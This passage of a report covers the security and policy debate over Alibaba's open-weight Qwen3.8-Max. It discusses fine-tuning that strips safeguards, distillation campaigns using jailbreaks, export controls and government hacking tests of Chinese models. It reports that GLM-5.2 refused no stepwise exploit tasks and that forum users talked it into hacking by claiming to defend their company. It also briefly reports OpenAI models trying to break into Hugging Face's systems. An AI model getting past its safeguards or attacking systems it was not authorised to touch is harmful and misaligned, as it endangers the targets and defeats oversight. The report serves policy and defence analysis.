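# Security and policy responses to Alibaba's release of the Qwen3.8-Max weights

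## What open weights are and why a release cannot be undone

On 3 August 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, a large language model. In July it had advertised the model as second only to Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic (Constantin, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, 2026). At the launch, Alibaba offered access through its own cloud service and promised to release the model's weights the following week (Alibaba, 2026). The weights appeared late on 12 August, Beijing time, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重*, 2026).

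Western governments, commentators and safety researchers mostly reacted to Chinese open-weight models as a group, which included Alibaba's release. They reacted most to Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot. The worry is much the same for each model, and it starts from what a download contains.

### What a download contains

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights through training, which means repeatedly feeding text through the program, comparing the output with what it should have been, and adjusting the weights slightly. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone who has them has the model. Copying them costs almost nothing, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries, puts the cost of developing a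 leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, under whatever licence. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner company, and users can only send it requests and read the replies. People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that rebuilding a model from scratch requires its training code and data, which many developers withhold. The difference hardly matters for security, because the weights are what an outsider needs to run and alter the model.

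The simplest use of the weights is to run the model privately. On Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, Alibaba's Qwen team lists commands for running the model in several standard programs. A company that runs it on its own machines needs no Alibaba account and sends Alibaba no data. The downloadable version handles only text. Alibaba reserves the name Qwen3.8-Max for the version on its own servers, which also accepts images and has built-in tools. Size is the practical limit. Even at one byte per number, the model's 2.4 trillion numbers fill 2.4 terabytes, so running it takes at least one server full of AI chips.

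Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. Developers do this to adapt a model to a task such as legal drafting, or to a language that the original developer neglected. They can then publish the altered copy, which others can alter again.

Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Training shifts a model's weights towards refusing, and more training can shift them back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects some of the experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on even harmless data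 can weaken a model's refusals, so a user may strip safeguards without meaning to.

None of these experiments used Qwen3.8-Max, which is more than thirty times the size of that Llama model, so the $200 cost does not apply to it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect that only well-resourced actors will have the computing power and expertise to misuse the largest models in this way. But they also note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. Some of the barrier would remain with a model this large, because people who downloaded it would still need their own servers or a hosting company willing to rent them some.

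### Which controls end at publication

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that the developer or a partner controls, and most of the developer's powers depend on that.

When customers use a model through its developer's service, the developer can ask who they are, turn some away and close accounts that break the rules. It can also scan requests for signs of abuse and trace them to a customer. It loses both powers over downloaded copies, because people can run them without an account and without sending the developer any requests. Tse and colleagues add that after publication the developer cannot trace misuse back to its source. Researchers are working on hidden signals that would identify a model's output or modified versions of the model, but these are harder to maintain once outsiders can edit the weights.

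A model's refusals can come from separate filters or from training. Closed developers commonly run filters on their servers that inspect each request or answer and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish these filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes them as trivial for the user to disable. Refusals trained into the weights are part of the download, and they are the kind that Lermen and colleagues removed.

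When the developer of an open-weight model finds a flaw, it can post a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and products built on the earlier copy keep the flaw. With a closed model, the developer can fix the flaw for every user at once.

A developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Fortune (2026) reported a more extreme case of withdrawal in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every user in the world after the US government barred foreigners from using them.

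Alibaba can still do all of this to Qwen3.8-Max on its own cloud, but not to copies held by others. Hugging Face and similar sites could take the files down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The licence still applies after publication, but only as a legal restriction. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

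Closed models are vulnerable too. Users get around their refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and Zhan and colleagues, whose work the *MAIAM* paper also cites, removed the protections of a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its own developer sold. Thieves could also steal closed weights, although according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no publicly confirmed theft was known as of December 2025. But the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond. As Tse and colleagues note, a developer can open a closed model at any later date, but nobody can close an open one. Because a mistaken release is permanent, while mistakenly withholding a model only causes a delay, researchers' proposals for safer release concentrate on the time before the upload.

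### The case for publishing weights

The arguments for open weights rest on the same facts. Users may have good reasons to want a model whose developer cannot monitor them, overcharge them or cut them off.

Researchers perhaps have the clearest case for open weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models, in their current state, are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or tries to explain their inner workings. Outsiders who can see only a closed model's answers cannot examine how it produces them. They also cannot be sure they are testing the same model twice, because a company may change it between tests without notice, as *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1, an open-weight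 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making possible independent safety studies of a near-frontier model, meaning one close to the most capable at the time.

Open weights can help protect privacy, because a hospital or bank can run the model on its own premises without sending its records to anyone.

The cost argument for open weights is weaker than it first looks. Downloaded weights carry no fee per request, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, lists the costs that replace it: computing, engineering, maintenance and checking results. For a model as large as Alibaba's, these costs probably push most users towards a hosting company. Those users lose part of the privacy benefit of running the model themselves, though they can still choose between hosts.

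The competition argument for open weights is that they let more organisations build and control AI. Few can afford to train a leading model, but open weights let the others start from a finished one. Open weights also protect users from being cut off. The shutdown of June 2026 showed how quickly a closed developer can recall a dangerous model, but also how an order from Washington can leave a company in Canada or Germany without its tools overnight. Nobody can withdraw a copy on the company's own servers this way, so for some users the irreversibility that alarms security officials is the main attraction of open weights.

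Cyber defence is the most contested item on the list. Defenders can use an open-weight model to draft repairs or to search for flaws in private code that they are not allowed to send to an outside service. Attackers can download the same model. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than capabilities improve and reach attackers, and they do not predict the outcome.

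The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may outweigh the added risk "in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this judgement in support of openness but leave out the condition. The omission favours Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, and the dispute over frontier models is about whether they meet that condition. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build the means to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that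 British and American government bodies have named restricting the release of frontier weights among the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

Much of the argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A new open-weight model that only matches an older one adds little marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

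### Distillation and export control

Distillation means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, with or without permission. The student's developer needs a great many of the teacher's answers but not its weights, so a closed model can still be distilled. Its owner can at least look for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

An export control is a rule that requires a licence to send a technology abroad or to give foreigners access to it. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers these rules for most commercial technology. In January 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to the list of controlled items. The law firm Perkins Coie noted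 that the rule did not cover open-weight models, and the Trump administration later chose not to enforce it.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic went further by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the models over the internet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as new law in practice, because the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a cloud server was not an export. Such rules can restrict what American companies send or offer abroad, but they do not stop Alibaba from posting its own weights in China.

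CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, is part of the standards agency NIST. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and examines rival countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors. Its newer name, given on NIST's page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name fits the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, tests leading models before and after their launch. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Open weights make part of this work easier, since both bodies can download a Chinese model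 and test it without asking its developer.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the country's export controls and could require Chinese companies to obtain a licence before publishing weights that foreigners can download. Such a requirement could hold back a future Qwen model, but it would not remove the copies of Qwen3.8-Max that people have already downloaded.

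## June 2026: US limits on Anthropic's models and the accusation against Alibaba

When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, it was already suing the Pentagon for putting it on a list of Chinese military companies, and Anthropic had accused it of copying Claude, the family of models that includes Fable 5. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US government, and had switched off its two best models for more than half of June. These disputes began before Qwen3.8-Max came out and were not about it, but if Anthropic's accusation is right, part of what Alibaba later gave away may have come from Claude.

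### The White House memo of April

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo on "adversarial distillation", meaning distillation without the developer's permission. According to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), Kratsios accused China and other foreign actors of campaigns to distill leading American models. He said the operators spread their requests over many proxy accounts and used jailbreaks, prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026).

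Kratsios wrote that distilled models fall short of the original's full performance but can look comparable on selected benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that distillation can be used to remove a model's security protections. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he called distillation a "fragile" foundation for a developer to build on because he expected detection methods to improve.

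In the memo, the government promised to share information with American AI companies about the campaigns and the people behind them, help the companies coordinate with one another, and work with them on best practices for detection and defence. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. Only this last promise could directly hurt a Chinese developer, and it committed the administration to very little. A commentary in Lawfare called the promised actions underwhelming. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a follow-up memo from the think tank IAPS, called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

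The day before, on 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone a little further by advancing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had extracted capabilities from American models, and would require it to publish a list of the offenders. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to trade in US technology. The president could also choose to freeze their property, and the article defends this discretion as a source of bargaining power.

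Alibaba was not yet a named target, and Kratsios named no company in the memo. In February, Anthropic had accused three smaller Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the same three. China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless, according to O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

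### Alibaba on the Pentagon's list

On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD to the Section 1260H list of companies that it says work with China's military. The update was broad and had nothing to do with any one AI model. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) counts 17 new parent companies, 48 new subsidiaries of companies already listed, and 10 removals. In February the Pentagon had briefly published a version that named Alibaba and Baidu.

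The listing restricts the Pentagon's own spending. The department would soon be unable to award contracts directly to listed companies, and from June 2027 restrictions would also cover purchases of their products through other suppliers. The listing imposes no sanctions and does not stop private investors from buying Alibaba's shares, according to B2B News' *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the Pentagon increasingly uses the list to keep companies from receiving research funding.

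Two lawyers, Slaughter and Smith (2026), advise companies with any connection to Pentagon contracts to check their supply chains for listed firms. They also see a risk for companies that share a lobbying firm with a listed firm. A defence contractor might therefore hesitate to build on a Qwen model. But the restrictions apply to Pentagon purchases, so they would not stop Alibaba from publishing weights, or an American company with no defence business from downloading them.

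Alibaba sued on 23 June in the federal court in San Jose, California, naming Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a defendant. The company wrote in its complaint that the designation had "no basis in fact or law", according to The Next Web's *Alibaba sues the Pentagon to get off its Chinese military companies list* (2026). It denies any affiliation with the Chinese military. It also complained that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process, according to KIRO 7 (2026). Although the listing has few direct legal effects, Cabili (2026) reports in *Alibaba sues the Pentagon* that the company said the label had already lost it business partners.

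Beijing responded on behalf of the listed companies as a group. The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman objected to what he called an overstretched concept of national security, according to *China slams US for labeling Chinese companies as supporting military* (Zhang, 2026). On 22 June, China's Ministry of Commerce barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to ten American entities. The same day, China took government procurement measures against 46 US companies (MOFCOM, 2026).

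### Anthropic's letter to the senators

On 10 June, two days after the listing, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, ahead of a hearing on AI. The letter became public on 24 June, when Reuters and Bloomberg reported on copies they had seen. Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters).

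Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. In February it had attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, so the Alibaba figure is about 1.7 times the other three combined. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models* (Eastland, Bloomberg) adds that the operators concentrated on software engineering and "agentic reasoning", the skill a model needs to carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic also told the senators that the campaign took place after the Kratsios memo and in defiance of it. By Anthropic's own dates, the campaign began the day before the memo, though nearly all of it came afterwards.

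Anthropic wanted the government to keep its export controls on advanced chips, penalise companies that distil without permission, and clarify antitrust guidance so that American developers could share information about distillation without fear of a lawsuit. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls do not cover distillation. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim were already planning an amendment to the annual defence bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms caught doing it. The administration was more cautious. Freifeld notes that the Commerce Department, wanting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, had held off putting even DeepSeek on its trade blacklist, although an interagency committee considered the company a security risk.

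Anthropic also had money at stake. Private investors valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to go public. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* describes losing customers to cheap imitations as a material risk for a company in that position. This is a reason to want evidence from someone other than Anthropic, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

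Alibaba had no comment for Bloomberg, and as of 8 July it had still not publicly addressed the distillation accusation, according to Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic’s Claude Code as of July 10* (2026). It reportedly told its staff to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July and to switch to Alibaba's own assistant, Qoder. The stated reason was an alleged backdoor in Claude Code, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026). This counter-accusation does not address whether the alleged distillation took place.

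### Eighteen days of export controls

By the time the letter became public, Anthropic had been unable to offer its two best models to anyone for twelve days. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide.

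The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning someone had found a way past the models' safeguards in some limited area. Freifeld reports that officials had a broader fear that military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern could use the models. The two accounts are compatible, because a jailbreak matters more if the model has dangerous capabilities. Defense One had reported in April that the newest American models had cyber capabilities that could threaten national security in the wrong hands.

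Anthropic and the department negotiated in private. On 26 June a defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls altogether. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this included "deemed" exports, which means giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards before the decision. Because the talks were private, outsiders have little basis for judging how serious the original flaw was or how well the new safeguards dealt with it.

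OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. DW reports that the government had asked it to restrict the model to vetted partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

Chinese developers stood to gain from the shutdown. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a letter on 4 August, the day after Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, in which senators complained that American models faced "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" while Chinese alternatives looked cheaper and more predictable. The senators were writing about Chinese models in general, but their point is strongest for open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely.

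### What the accusation shows

By Anthropic's figures, the operators sent about 640,000 requests a day over the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, or about seven a second. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges in that period, or only about 26 a day, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send.

The average is calculated as if every account was active throughout. If Anthropic kept closing accounts while the operators opened new ones, fewer were active at a time and each sent more requests a day. If each account lasted a week, for example, about 3,900 would have been active on any given day, each sending about 165 requests. That is heavy but plausible use for someone writing software with an AI agent. A single account would hardly stand out, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom O'Brien interviewed in April, compared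 separating distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

The low average is also consistent with some of the traffic coming from Alibaba staff doing ordinary work. Alibaba's July instruction to uninstall Anthropic's products suggests that some staff had been using them, although Anthropic's terms barred Chinese companies from its models. Staff using Claude for ordinary work would also have sent mostly programming requests. Anthropic may well be able to distinguish such use from collection for training, since it can see the requests, and it told the senators that the campaign resembled earlier ones it had attributed to Chinese developers. But the figures alone don't show how many of the 28.8 million answers were collected for training.

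In September, the US government gave some support to Anthropic's accusation. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Alibaba of distilling Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models. This makes Anthropic's allegation about April to June more plausible but does not confirm it, because it concerns an earlier period. The agencies also made a broader claim, quoted in CyberScoop, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how Chinese AI companies develop their models. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), they thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the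 campaigns. China's embassy rejected the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Even if Anthropic is right about every exchange, heavy querying is evidence of an attempt to distil, but there appears to be no public evidence of how much Qwen3.8-Max gained. Alibaba had time to train on Claude's answers, since the alleged campaign ended 59 days before the launch and the one in the advisory ended months earlier. Only Alibaba could measure the effect, either from its training records or by training the model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results.

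The model's test scores cannot show how much it owes to distillation, because a developer can reach a high score through distillation, its own research or a mixture of the two. Kratsios himself thought that distilled models fall short of their originals. The Just Security article takes the scale and persistence of the campaigns as a sign that distillation is valuable to Chinese developers. Although it argues for sanctions, it concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one developer. That judgement was based on evidence from the spring, before the letter about Alibaba came out, but the letter as reported does not show how central distillation is to Alibaba either.

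The same article cites researchers who studied the Chinese AI industry and argue that capabilities taken by a few developers spread to others through published methods and open-weight releases, and that penalties aimed at named companies cannot easily stop this spread. This matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because if Qwen3.8-Max does contain something taken from Claude, it was released with the weights, and a sanction on Alibaba would not get it back.

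## July 2026: Kimi K3 and the government tests of Chinese models

In the month before Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, the British and American governments published three assessments of Chinese open-weight models, covering DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. These assessments supplied most of the official figures that Western readers then had for judging how a new Chinese open-weight model might be misused.

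Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The planned release soon prompted debate in Washington about restricting Chinese models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, slightly more than Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in its comparison. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, and that this had somewhat weakened its performance elsewhere. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but a government test gave his suspicion some support a week after the launch.

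### UK AISI's estimate of the lag

On 17 July UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar scores, then counts the months between their release dates. Defenders can use that interval to prepare, since they already know roughly what attackers will be able to do without safeguards once an open-weight model catches up with the best closed models.

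The institute first tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. It grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well at all four grades of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

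The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. UK AISI gave detailed results for one range, "The Last Ones", in which the model starts with access to a company's network and has to get through 32 steps across four subnetworks and about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. The institute could not tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. Clark leaned towards something like the second explanation, and took the wider gap as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest.

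These two comparisons produce the headline figure of four to seven months. It fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had never been at the frontier for hacking. The figure therefore describes the best open-weight model at the time, and others may be further behind. UK AISI contrasts it with a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is fairly limited, because the earlier figure comes from internal tests and the newer one from only two models.

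The institute acknowledged other limits. It regards the range results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that the lag is "not predictive" of whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before that jump.

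### CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI had been measuring the same gap with a method borrowed from school exams. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out on 1 May, CAISI treated models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

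A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises towards certainty as its ability exceeds the difficulty by more. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

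By this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results and included two benchmarks that are not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have prepared for them. V4 Pro looked worse on both. Readers therefore had reason to wait for tests that Alibaba did not choose before accepting its claim to be second only to Fable 5.

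CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, the same day as UK AISI's analysis. The assessment describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The hacking result agrees with UK AISI's results on short tasks.

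The newest closed models scored well above GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests. This public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit (a working attack on the flaw) it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

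Z.ai had also rated its own model generously, placing GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers, as any outsider with the money could. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which stated no malicious purpose and required it to build an attack step by step over as many as 300 messages. Its safeguards seem to respond to how a request is worded and hardly at all to the work itself. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

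CAISI did find that none of the publicly known attacks that hide instructions in an email or document hijacked the model.

All the refusal results come from prompting alone. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust, so the tests give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. For the same reason, a good refusal score for Qwen3.8-Max would be very little evidence that its safeguards could stop a capable attacker with a copy of the weights.

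GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The GLM-5.2 result is consistent with CAISI's finding if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, stated no malicious purpose, but The Next Web does not describe the tasks in enough detail to be sure. It also reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although the company co-wrote the general framework by Tse and colleagues.

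A model that refuses nothing is also useful to defenders. When OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help fend them off. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

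Criminals had noticed GLM-5.2 before the governments published anything. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios, for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, about June posts on Russian-language forums describing how easily users could persuade the model to do hacking tasks, for instance by claiming to be protecting their own company. He also said that much of the AI-written malware found in real attacks was not very good yet.

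### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, a week after its launch and before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and far behind the best American models. The assessment's text rounds some of the scores, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ones from the charts.

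| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target and is the most serious result an exploit can have.

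On the cyber range, though, K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models already on the market had also done it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

"The Last Ones" is easier than most real targets. It has no defenders watching for intruders and no defensive software, models aren't penalized for steps that would set off an alarm, and its builders deliberately included a route to the goal. A company with a competent security team might well have stopped K3 on its one successful run, but many schools, clinics and small firms have no such team.

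The institutes called their assessment preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only a selective set of tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Small differences between models also call for some caution, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in this assessment than in CAISI's own report, and K3 leads it by only about eight points. The gap between K3 and the American models is far too large for such variation to explain. However, the institutes did not name the American models they averaged, as Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so the gap is hard to express as a lead in months.

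They also tested those models without the outer layer of safeguards that paying customers get, to measure the most the models could do. K3 did not refuse to build exploits or attack the range. For a criminal choosing between K3 and a closed model on general sale, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the one between 32 and 76.

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on exploits. Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but little exploit work, and a model trained on them might have the same imbalance. If so, Qwen3.8-Max might have it too, since Anthropic said the operators it linked to Alibaba had concentrated on software engineering and long independent tasks.

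GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this guess well. Researchers at the security company Graphistry told Axios that it might also be a distillation of American models, yet CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking ability.

### Whether the token limit hides what these models can do

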